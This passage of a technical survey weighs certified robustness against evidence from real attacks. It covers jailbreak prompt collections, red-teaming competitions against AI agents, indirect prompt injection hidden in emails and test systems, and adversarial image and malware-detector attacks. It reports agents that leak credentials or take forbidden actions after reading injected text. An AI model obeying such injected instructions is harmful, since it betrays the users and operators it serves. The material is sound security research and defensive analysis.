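*Do Anything Now* (2023) found that jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times the length of ordinary prompts, and grew longer over time. Its collection contained 1,405 different jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar places, according to *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (2025). If the harmful request takes 20 of the 555 tokens, the attacker has added 535. Kumar and colleagues' tests of erase-and-check allowed for only 20 added tokens.

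Most of these jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. A filter for role-play would therefore block many innocent users.

Other collections found a similar mixture of methods. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) gathered 448 prompts from forums, code repositories and other websites and sorted them into five categories. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found that real users combined tricks of style, genre, formatting and context. Their prompts contained more tricks on average than those from three automated methods that rephrase requests in ordinary language, including PAIR. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cited research that identified 131 online communities devoted to jailbreaks. The communities' recurring strategies included unrestricted characters, invented settings and claims that the usual rules didn't apply.

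A prompt's popularity on a forum is weak evidence that it still works. *PrompTrend* (2025) tested jailbreaks from online communities and found average success rates of 2.8% for Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. These rates are for existing prompts, and an attacker who adapts a prompt to one model may do better.

### Jailbreak attempts in chat logs

Chat logs include attempts that people made once and forgot, as well as the kind of prompts that people thought worth sharing in forum collections. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. Most came from ordinary chatbot use, but two of the datasets came from public events at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, where people tested language models.

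An automatic classifier scored each conversation for toxic language. The researchers counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's text was toxic, and as a successful attempt if the reply was toxic too. By this definition, 110,229 conversations, or 5%, were attempts, and a third of those succeeded.

The researchers then compared successful attempts, failed attempts and ordinary conversations in a sample of about 104,000 conversations, using 12 measures that included length, variety of vocabulary and predictability. Of the 36 comparisons, 33 showed negligible differences. The largest difference was in length. A message picked at random from a successful attempt would be longer than one picked from an ordinary conversation about 60% of the time.

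Creo and colleagues conclude that real jailbreaks are hardly more complex than normal conversation. This is plausible, but their definition of a jailbreak makes it hard to be sure. It may include a user swearing at the chatbot and miss a polite request for help with a forged passport. The 5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how common jailbreaks are. The forum prompts, which researchers identified by their purpose, were noticeably longer than ordinary ones, though this may be partly because they are templates that people copy and reuse.

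In one of the datasets of chat logs, toxic replies became less common in June 2023, although users' messages stayed about as toxic and complex as before. Creo and colleagues attribute this drop to updates to the models behind ChatGPT.

### The rarity of machine-optimised strings

Much of the research on certificates for language models has tested defences against GCG's machine-optimised suffixes. These suffixes seem to be rare in practice. Anthropic describes none in its case studies of cyber operations, influence campaigns, surveillance, weapons, biology and fraud, and the methods it does describe use ordinary language.

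Optimised strings are more common in collections that researchers put together for testing. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers, and the other nine included role-play, instructions disguised as data, and optimised strings. The selection was deliberate, so it doesn't show how often attackers use each type.

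The absence of these strings from the misuse reports is stronger evidence than the absence of tiny pixel changes from the phishing studies, because an analyst would probably notice gibberish. The chat-log study is less informative here, because a few thousand strange prompts among 2.2 million conversations would hardly affect its averages. None of these sources gives a percentage, but it is probably very low.

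Attackers have little reason to use GCG. GCG's search requires the model's internal parameters, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep private. An attacker could run the search on a freely available model and hope that the result also works on a private one, but inventing a story or claiming to be a student takes less effort. Apruzzese and colleagues found that phishers also preferred the easiest methods that worked.

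Attackers can use another language model to write and revise prompts in ordinary language, and they can test thousands of versions automatically, as in the attempt to extract Claude's reasoning. Ordinary language therefore doesn't prove that a person wrote a prompt, and a filter that looks for gibberish would miss these prompts.

### Red-teaming competitions

In red teaming, people look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with its owner's permission. Organisers of red-teaming competitions can record every attempt, including the failures, so the competitions provide success rates, which misuse reports lack.

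*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) describes a classroom exercise in which 48 students at an Italian university each spent two hours attacking a language model with seven billion parameters. They produced 1,364 conversations, with an average of 2.95 attacking messages each. The researchers sorted the techniques into seven families, and role-play was among the most common. A filter that checks only the first message could miss many attacks of this kind, because the harmful aim may emerge later.

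*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a much larger competition in March and April 2025. It tested AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to send emails or make purchases. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The UK government's AI Security Institute helped sponsor the competition and coordinated the judging with its US counterpart.

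Participants could attack an agent directly in conversation or put instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page or a log file. The table shows the success rates.

| What the attacker wanted | Direct attacks | Instructions in outside material | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| A forbidden action, such as an unauthorised purchase | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
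| Prohibited content, such as malicious code | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| A harmful goal that overrides the agent's rules | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%, well below the 12.7% in the table. The paper defines its success rate as a share of user sessions, and a session may contain several attempts, which probably explains the difference.

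A low success rate per attempt offers little protection against a persistent attacker. The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one try per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, most models broke their rules in nearly all the scenarios.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Criminals have successfully used indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in outside material that a model reads. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking attacker who planted instructions in the automated test system of a company that sells AI services. The system revealed its login credentials, including access keys for several providers' AI models. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

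*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that tested only this type of attack. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker writes one of the emails and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the assistant performed a harmful action and did not reveal it in its answer to the user.

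The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate was 4.8% for agents that used tools such as email, 3.1% for those that operated a computer through its screen and 2.5% for those that wrote code. Across models, it ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. None of the 27 strategies was far better than the average. The most successful, text that imitates the model's own reasoning, worked in 4.3% of attempts.

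These rates are much lower than the 27.1% in the earlier competition, but this doesn't prove that agents have become safer. The models and scenarios differed, the second competition usually required the attacker to hide the result, and the two papers counted attempts differently.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely have this information. But the average includes beginners' failed experiments, so an expert could exceed it. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

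*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes another competition in which the organisers fixed the user's task and participants wrote only the injected text.

Hidden instructions are a partial exception to the rule that language-model attacks have no starting input. The attacker controls one email or web page, while the user's request and the rest of the conversation are fixed. A defender could therefore compare the agent's behaviour with and without the attacker's text, as with a patch on an image.

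The comparison with patches has limits. A patch certificate depends on the patch being small, while an email may be longer than everything else in the conversation. The defender also has to know which parts of the input an attacker could have written. And unlike a sticker on a stop sign, which should never change the label, an email is supposed to influence the assistant. If a colleague writes that a meeting has moved, the assistant's summary should change.

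Guaranteeing that an assistant's output stays the same whatever an email contains would make the assistant useless. A more practical guarantee would rule out certain actions, such as sending money, regardless of the email's content. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and prevent untrusted text from controlling its actions.

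## Controlled experiments: certified and robustly trained models under other attacks

Laboratory tests can show whether a more robust model would have stopped an attack, which field data seldom do. Researchers take a model that resists small changes and attack it in another way, such as with warping, snow or stickers. If resistance to small changes also helped against these attacks, certified models might be safer than their certificates prove.

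Most of these tests use adversarial training. During training, an attack alters the images, and the network has to label the altered versions correctly. The trained network often resists similar attacks, but there is no proof that it does.

### Attacks that the network didn't meet in training

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, using eight attacks at various strengths. They then scored how well networks trained on small changes withstood six other attacks: sparse pixel changes (L1), warping, JPEG compression errors, fog, snow and a striped noise pattern. A score of 100 means a network does as well as networks trained specifically against that attack. The table shows scores for networks trained against L-infinity changes.

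| Largest change per value in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against L-infinity attacks | Average score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 level | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against small changes tripled the score against other attacks. But increasing the size of the changes beyond about 4 levels made the network better at resisting L-infinity attacks and worse at resisting the others. Training in L2 carried over somewhat better, with a best average score of 50.7.

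In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced the benchmark with a harder one on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its eight attacks include wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons, pixelation, warping and snow. Each attack has full access to the network and searches for the most damaging version of its pattern up to a set strength. The researchers also ran a study with people to check that the altered pictures kept their meaning.

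| Network | Unaltered pictures | L-infinity attack, 4/255 | Average over the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against L-infinity changes of 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against L2 changes of 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, trained against L-infinity changes of 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
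| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary training on a very large scale | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

The three ResNet-50 networks give the cleanest comparison because they have the same design. L2 training raised the average from 1.6% to 13.9% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 20 percentage points. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network without adversarial training, did better than both robust ResNets on the eight attacks, even though the small-change attack fooled it on every picture.

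A network could therefore resist the other attacks without resisting small changes, although Kaufmann and colleagues found that the two kinds of resistance were correlated across all their networks. Mangal and colleagues' argument that small-ball robustness is a minimum requirement still holds, since anybody who can edit pixels would defeat ConvNeXt-V2-large. But the result weakens the case for using small-change scores to rank models that will face other attacks.

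The averages also hide large differences between attacks. The L2-trained ResNet-50 labelled 39.7% of pictures correctly under the JPEG attack, which is closely related to small pixel changes, but 0.3% when the attack laid coloured polygons over the picture. An overlay is much closer than the JPEG attack to what the Chinese advertisers did. None of the eight attacks crops a picture, rotates it or removes a logo.

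Changes to training other than stronger attacks also helped. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix data augmentation to L-infinity training at 4/255 raised the average from 37.3% to 45.1% and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 89.3% to 91.4%.

### Training on perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to replace the Lp norm with a distance closer to human vision. They measured the distance between two pictures by running both through a neural network and comparing the network's internal values. To test it, they showed people pairs of pictures for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. The average distance for each type of attack correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. They then trained a classifier against the worst changes they could find within a limit on this distance.

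The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column is the share of images that a network labelled correctly under all five attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
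| Against L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Against warping | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Against perceptual changes | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

A network that resists one attack may have almost no resistance to another. The network trained against warping classified 65.3% of images correctly under that attack, but only 1.2% under L2 changes. Perceptual training did much better against all five attacks together, without using any of them in training. Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation is that equally noticeable attacks have very different Lp sizes but similar perceptual distances, so one moderate limit on perceptual distance covers them all.

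Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack, which searches within the perceptual limit, still reduced this network's accuracy to 2.4%. The 32.5% figure therefore covers only five particular attacks, and a new one could lower it. They also say that patches fall outside their threat model because people can see them, so the training does not prepare a network for attacks that use stickers.

### What carry-over means for certified models

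Mangal and colleagues cite papers from 2019 and 2020 as evidence that better Lp robustness can improve robustness to other changes. The experiments above support that claim but provide no way to predict when the improvement will happen. *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) makes the same criticism of the field, that researchers who know a defence resists one attack have little idea which others it will resist.

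The benchmark's main tables include robustly trained networks but no certified ones. Certifying a network doesn't change its behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the proof itself to add robustness to other attacks. Training for certification and smoothing do change behaviour, and either might help against other attacks as adversarial training does, but these tables can't show whether they do. The best evidence about certified networks under larger perturbations comes from researchers who tried to fool both the networks and their certificates.

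### Certificates for wrong labels

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) looked for changes that were large in Lp norm but still looked natural. Their changes are smooth and mostly lighten or darken parts of a picture, as a shadow would. The researchers wanted the model to give a wrong label with a large certified radius, so the attack had to move the picture well inside the region where the model gives that label, not just across its boundary.

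One version of the attack succeeded against randomized smoothing on every picture the classifier had given an answer for. A more restricted version, which made the same change to all three colour channels, succeeded on 98.5%. The table compares the average certified radii of unaltered and attacked pictures.

| Pictures | Noise level σ | Average radius, unaltered | Average radius, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
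| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked pictures had slightly larger radii than the genuine ones, so an operator who trusted pictures with large radii would have trusted the attacked ones slightly more. On ImageNet, this was not true at the higher noise levels. But to save computing time, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet picture, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

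The attack also worked on networks certified by bound propagation. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, about 33% of attacked CIFAR-10 images received a wrong label with a certificate, while only about 28% of unaltered images received the right label with one. At 2/255, the paper's table implies that the attack succeeded on nearly half of the images, which contradicts the roughly 15% given in its text.

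In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (2026), Vo, Haq and colleagues showed that much smaller changes are enough. They confined the changes to the parts of a picture that matter most to the classifier. For each setting, they attacked 100 ImageNet pictures that the model had labelled correctly, with L2 limits from 2 to 10. In one example, the older attack needed a change of about 13 and theirs needed 4.

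They also tested newer defences. At σ = 0.25, their attack made a smoothed ensemble of three networks mislabel close to 100% of pictures, while the older attack levelled off at about 40%. Against DensePure, a smoothing method with a diffusion denoiser, the success rate ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the size of the change. Forcing a particular wrong label was harder. This worked on more than 80% of pictures for the ensemble at σ = 0.25, and less often with stronger noise.

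Some attacks that failed to produce the intended label were still useful to an attacker because they made the model abstain. When Vo and colleagues tried to force a particular label with a perturbation of size 2, a single smoothed network at σ = 0.5 abstained on 84% of the images.

It is less certain how natural the altered pictures look. Participants in an online study preferred the new attack's pictures to the older attack's in 58% to 74% of comparisons, but this doesn't show whether people would notice a change from the original.

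### Why the proofs remain valid

None of these attacks disproves a certification theorem. In the example with a change of 4, the original picture had a certified radius of 0.40, and the altered one had a certified radius of 1.23 for the wrong label. Both certificates can be true because the pictures are farther apart than the sum of the two radii, 1.63, so the certified regions don't overlap.

At σ = 0.25, an attack could easily move the input outside the certified ball around the original, because smoothing at that noise level can't certify a radius above about 1 and the smallest change Vo and colleagues allowed was 2. As the theorem described earlier implies, the operator can't tell from the certificate that this happened. Both papers say the certificates remain correct and warn against treating a large radius as a sign that the label is right.

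These experiments make that warning much stronger than the theorem does. Under the theorem, a wrong label can have a certificate, but the theorem doesn't establish how hard such labels are to produce. In the experiments, an attacker with full access to the model could produce them easily.

### Certified radii as a guide for attackers

A published certificate can also help an attacker who wants to change a picture as little as possible. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the attacker can skip any change within the certified radius of the original, because changes that small can't alter the label. Once the attacker has found a changed picture that gets a wrong label, the certificate for that label gives the amount of the change that can be undone while the label stays wrong.

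They compared an attack that uses this information with PGD, a standard attack that doesn't. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, both succeeded on just over 90% of pictures, with a median L2 change of 0.83 for the new attack and 0.92 for PGD. On ImageNet, the median was 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for PGD, and the new attack took about 4 seconds per picture, compared with 51 for PGD. But the new attack succeeded on only 63% of the ImageNet pictures, compared with 82% for PGD. The medians leave out failures, so some of the difference between them may come from PGD's success on harder pictures.

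The same results show roughly how conservative the certificates are. For CIFAR-10 images on which the new attack succeeded, the perturbation it found was typically 56% larger than the certified radius. For an image with a radius of 0.5, a perturbation of about 0.78 would then be enough to cause a misclassification. On ImageNet, the perturbation was typically 127% larger than the radius, which could mean that the certificates were looser or that the attack's search was weaker.

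Cullen and colleagues advise operators to keep certificates confidential. Withholding the radius isn't enough if the system still publishes its vote shares, because anyone who knows the noise level can calculate the radius from them. Secrecy gives no protection against an attacker who has the model and can compute the certificates directly. It also prevents deployers from showing customers the certificate for each answer.

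This kind of help matters only when a small change is useful to the attacker, and it rarely was for the advertisers and phishers in the field studies.

### Traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars

A deployed product contains more than one model, and the rest of the system can make an attack harder or easier. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) took published attacks that had mostly been tested on academic models and tried them on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of one system, but they didn't generalise, and overall success was much lower than the earlier papers suggested.

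The researchers attribute much of the difference to memory. Many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, even if they no longer detect it in later frames. If a sticker has a 95% chance of hiding a sign in each video frame, and the frames are independent, it has only a 21% chance of hiding the sign in all 30 frames of a video. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the true figure is probably higher, but the per-frame success rate still overstates the danger of a hidden sign.

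Memory has the opposite effect on fake signs. If the system mistakes a poster for a stop sign in 5% of frames, and a single mistake is enough, the same calculation gives the attacker a 79% chance of success. A certificate covers only one frame, so in both cases a deployer would have to work out what it implies for the whole approach to the sign.

### Thirteen bytes in a malware detector

The strongest evidence that small changes can matter in a product comes from Gmail. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied how Gmail scans attachments. Thorough scanning is slow, so the system first identifies each file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type. It identifies types partly with Magika, a neural network that Google had also released publicly.

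Magika reads 1,536 bytes of a file, however long the file is. The researchers changed a few of these bytes in files of seven common formats, including PDF, Word and ZIP, without damaging the files. Changing 13 bytes, less than 1% of what the network reads, was enough to make Magika misidentify the file type in 90% of cases.

The 90% success rate is against Magika, not against the malware scanners behind it. For the complete system, the researchers report one proof of concept, in which Gmail delivered a malicious PDF with no file extension to an account they controlled. The missing extension might stop some victims' computers from opening the file. Nasr and colleagues worked with Gmail's staff, who have since deployed a more robust version. Against that version, an attacker with substantial resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

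This is an exception to the rule that calculated changes take more effort than they are worth. Misleading a public neural network took very little work compared with disguising malware from a specialised scanner. Keeping the model private would have given only partial protection. When the researchers attacked a copy they had trained themselves and then tried the altered files on the original, changing 10 bytes worked 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a direct attack. Training more copies raised the success rate.

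A certificate for 13 changed bytes would have stopped these particular files, but nothing limits a malware author to 13 bytes. Nasr and colleagues found that most common binary formats leave room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of the file. Nobody looks at those bytes, so an attacker gains nothing by changing fewer of them. The attack needed so few changes because the network was weak. A certificate would need a radius in the hundreds or thousands of bytes to limit the attacker much.

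### Models that ignore changes in meaning

A larger radius can be worse, because a model can also be too insensitive to changes in the image. In a small picture of a road sign, "30" and "80" may differ by about a dozen pixels. If each of those pixels changes by half the range from black to white in all three colours, the L2 size of the change is 3. A model with a certificate at radius 3 around the "30" would have to classify the "80" as "30" too. Faint noise of the same L2 size, spread over the whole picture, would not change the sign's meaning, so no single L2 radius suits both kinds of change.

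Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, deliberately produced such failures. They made small changes to handwritten digits that altered which digit people saw, but kept the changes within the size that robust models had learned to ignore. Some of the models had certificates guaranteeing that changes of this size would not alter their labels, so they kept the original labels, which were now wrong.

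The researchers also found that defences against the usual attacks made models worse at noticing changes of this kind. They attribute this trade-off partly to the data. A standard dataset may contain a feature that predicts the label and survives very large changes, and a network can score well by relying on that feature and ignoring details that people use. Ghiasi and colleagues suspected something similar in a smoothed classifier with adversarial training. It gave unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures an average radius of 0.60, compared with 0.47 for ordinary smoothing, but their attack still produced wrong labels with an average radius of 0.65.

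Certified accuracy can't detect this failure, because the model that classifies both signs as "30" would be counted as correct on the original picture at radius 3.

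## What share of observed attacks a certificate covers

Field studies describe perturbations with words such as "noise" or "stickers", while certificates state distances, angles or numbers of edits, so comparing them requires some conversion.

### Field changes in certificate units

Nobody can measure exactly how far the Chinese advertisers moved their pictures, because the originals are missing. But Yuan and colleagues imitated several of the alterations on 250 ordinary pornographic pictures, and their settings allow a rough calculation. Their mildest noise had a variance of 0.083, which on a 224 by 224 colour picture gives a typical L2 size of

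$$\sqrt{0.083 \times 150{,}528} \approx 112.$$

Pixel values can't go below black or above white, and clipping the noise to that range reduces its L2 size to about 104 on a mid-grey picture and 79 on a completely black one. The black sticker in the earlier example has an L2 size of 43. Making a mid-grey picture 20% transparent in front of a white page changes every value by 0.1, which gives an L2 size of 39.

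Certified L2 radii on ImageNet mostly run from about 0.5 to 3. The mildest noise has an L2 norm 37 times the top of that range, and the sticker's is 14 times. Both figures are illustrations rather than measurements of the advertisers' pictures. The real noise may have been weaker, but it was too visible to have an L2 norm of 3 or less.

A model may still resist noise that its certificate doesn't cover. If an advert has noise of variance 0.083 and randomized smoothing adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the total has a standard deviation of about 0.38. A classifier trained on pictures with noise of standard deviation 0.5 would probably recognise many such adverts. The certificate doesn't prove this, but a defender could test it on noisy pictures.

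### Techniques and the certificates closest to them

The table pairs each observed technique with the type of certificate that comes closest to covering it. The percentages are shares of the 4,353 pornographic adverts, and the phishing counts come from the roughly 100 pages collected in July 2022.

| Observed technique | How often | Certificate that could contain it | Assumption that fails first |
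|---|---|---|---|
| Visible noise | 48.9% of adverts | L2 or L-infinity ball | The change is small |
| Stickers over parts of the picture | 34.8% of adverts | Patch | There is one patch, no larger than the defender planned for |
| Rotation | 24.9% of adverts | Range of angles | The angle is at most 30 degrees |
| Blur | 19.0% of adverts | Range of blur widths | The blur is Gaussian |
| Colour change | 3.7% of adverts | Range of brightness and contrast | All three colours change in the same way |
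| Texture laid over the picture | 3.0% of adverts | L2 ball | The change is small |
| Transparency and overlaid pictures | 1% of adverts | Range of brightness and contrast | The background is one plain colour |
| Nearly invisible change | None of 4,353 adverts | L2 or L-infinity ball | The change is within the certified radius |
| Logo stretched | 11 uses in phishing | Range of sizes | Height and width change by the same factor |
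| Logo missing or replaced | 25 uses in phishing | Patch | The rest of the page identifies the company |
| Page hidden from the scanner | Unknown | None | The model receives the page |
| False role or purpose in a prompt | Unknown | Number of edits | There is a starting text a few edits away |
| Harmful work split across messages | Unknown | None | One input contains the whole request |
| Machine-optimised string after a request | None in Anthropic's case studies | Erase-and-check | The string is short and the request keeps its wording |
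| Instructions hidden in a document | Unknown | Number of inserted tokens | The hidden text is short |

Blur comes closest to being covered by a certificate. Yuan and colleagues imitated it by averaging over squares 3 to 9 pixels across, which spreads each pixel by a standard deviation of at most 2.6 pixels. Li and colleagues certified blur with a standard deviation of up to 6 pixels. But their proof requires two blurs in a row to equal one larger blur of the same kind, which is true of Gaussian blurs but not of averages over squares. Whether the certificate applies could therefore depend on which blur tool the advertiser used.

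Certified rotation ranges match real attacks less well than they appear to in the table. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, turning a picture by 90 or 180 degrees hardly affected the filters, but turning it by 45 degrees made it much harder to detect. An advertiser who tries a few angles will probably settle on one outside the certified range.

Adding up the percentages for the covered techniques wouldn't give the share of covered adverts, because many adverts combined several techniques. A picture that is blurred, rotated and partly hidden by a sticker is covered only by a certificate for all three changes together, not by a separate certificate for each.

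The counts also imply that at least 88 adverts had none of the seven alterations. The counts add up to 5,897 uses, and the 816 adverts with three or more alterations account for at least 2,448 of them. That leaves at most 3,449 uses for the other 3,537 adverts. The filters may have misjudged unaltered pictures, which certificates don't prevent.

Nearly half of the adverts had visible noise, which puts them outside every ImageNet certificate described here, whatever other techniques the advertisers used. At most 51% of the adverts could therefore lie inside such a certificate. The true share is probably far lower, because the other techniques also break the certificates' assumptions.

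### Bounds on nearly invisible changes

The absence of nearly invisible changes from the adverts limits how common they can have been. If a share $q$ of all such adverts used them, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent adverts would be $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/4353} \approx 0.07\%.$$

This bound applies only to that sample, and it depends on what counts as an independent observation. The search covered only the 35.6% of adverts that had escaped all four filters, so it would have missed a picture that fooled only one filter. Most adverts (3,981) shared sexual content with at least one other advert. Grouping adverts by shared content or contact details gave 19 campaigns with more than ten adverts each.

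| What counts as one observation | Observations, none with a nearly invisible change | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Any evasive advert | 4,353 | 0.07% |
| An advert that escaped all four filters | About 1,550 | 0.19% |
| An advert that shared no sexual content with another | 372 | 0.8% |
| A campaign with more than ten adverts | 19 | 15% |

The bounds differ by a factor of about 200, although they all come from one collection. The data make it very unlikely that nearly invisible changes were common among the adverts, but they can't rule out that one advertiser in ten could make them.

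The phishing data give weaker bounds. Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign of gradient-based attacks in their 100 pages, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of such attacks among similar pages. Ji and colleagues' larger study doesn't tighten this bound, because it didn't determine what caused many low similarity scores.

All of these figures overstate what a certificate would cover, because a change can be nearly invisible and still exceed the certified radius.

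Nobody can combine the studies' results into an overall percentage, because the studies have no common unit. One advert, posted 4,171 times by 251 accounts, could count as one attack or as thousands. An overall share would also depend largely on how many phishing pages are counted as equal to one company with millions of fake dating messages.

### The price of robustness

Even a rough bound helps a deployer who would have to give up accuracy for robustness. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, worked out when this is worthwhile. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that the robust model loses. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs. If a successful attack does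 as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the robust model is the better choice only when

$$z < pA.$$

For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

If robustness helps against only a share $s$ of the attacks, the limit falls to about $spA$. With $s$ at 0.07%, the upper bound for the adverts, the robust model could make only one extra mistake in about 150,000 inputs before losing its advantage. Losing a full percentage point of accuracy would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did about 1,500 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

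Some attacks cost a company far more than ordinary errors do. In an example from Raff and colleagues, a loan fraudster sends the money to a country that won't return it, whereas an honest customer who received a loan by mistake might pay it back. They still advise most companies to change the system around the model rather than build a robust model.

### Whether attackers would switch to small changes

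The calculation assumes today's mix of attacks won't change. If stickers and blur stopped working against filters, attackers might switch to small calculated perturbations, and a certificate could then cover a much larger share of attacks.

Apruzzese and colleagues' own explanation, that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, supports this objection. However, of the 88 papers on attacking machine learning that they found at the main security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

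In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) estimated how many accounts an attacker would lose to bans. The attacker submits many versions of a picture to a filter and learns from which ones pass. Each rejected upload brings the attacker closer to a ban, so they designed their attack to cause fewer rejections. Against a commercial pornography filter, it typically needed 311 uploads, of which the filter flagged 79. Facebook restricts an account after seven violations, so under such a policy the attacker would use up about 12 accounts per picture.

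The resulting changes were noticeable, at 32 brightness levels per value, or an L2 size of up to 49. Smaller L2 changes took more attempts. One of Debenedetti and colleagues' methods needed 686 flagged attempts, or 98 accounts by the same rule, to reach a size of 10 on ImageNet pictures. They concluded that L2 attacks of this kind may not be worthwhile.

An attacker can avoid rejected uploads by calculating the change on a different model and hoping that it also fools the target. Such transfer attacks had limited success in 2023 but have improved greatly. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tried to make commercial models describe one picture as another. Their method finds the areas that matter most by covering parts of the picture and having a freely available model describe what remains. It then calculates a change that fools eight freely available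 image encoders. With changes of up to 16 levels per value, the attack succeeded on 93% of pictures for GPT-5, 81% for Gemini-3.5-Flash and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, without any trials on the target. It took about six minutes per picture.

A second version of the attack first sends 121 queries to the target model, which costs 15 to 21 cents per image. The table shows how its success depended on the size of the change to the image.

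| Largest change per value | Largest possible L2 size | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 6.1 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 levels | 12.2 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 levels | 24.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The test for success was lenient. Even at 16 levels, only 22% of GPT-5's descriptions matched all three keywords for the intended picture. But an advertiser doesn't need all three to match, because any innocent description would get the picture past a filter.

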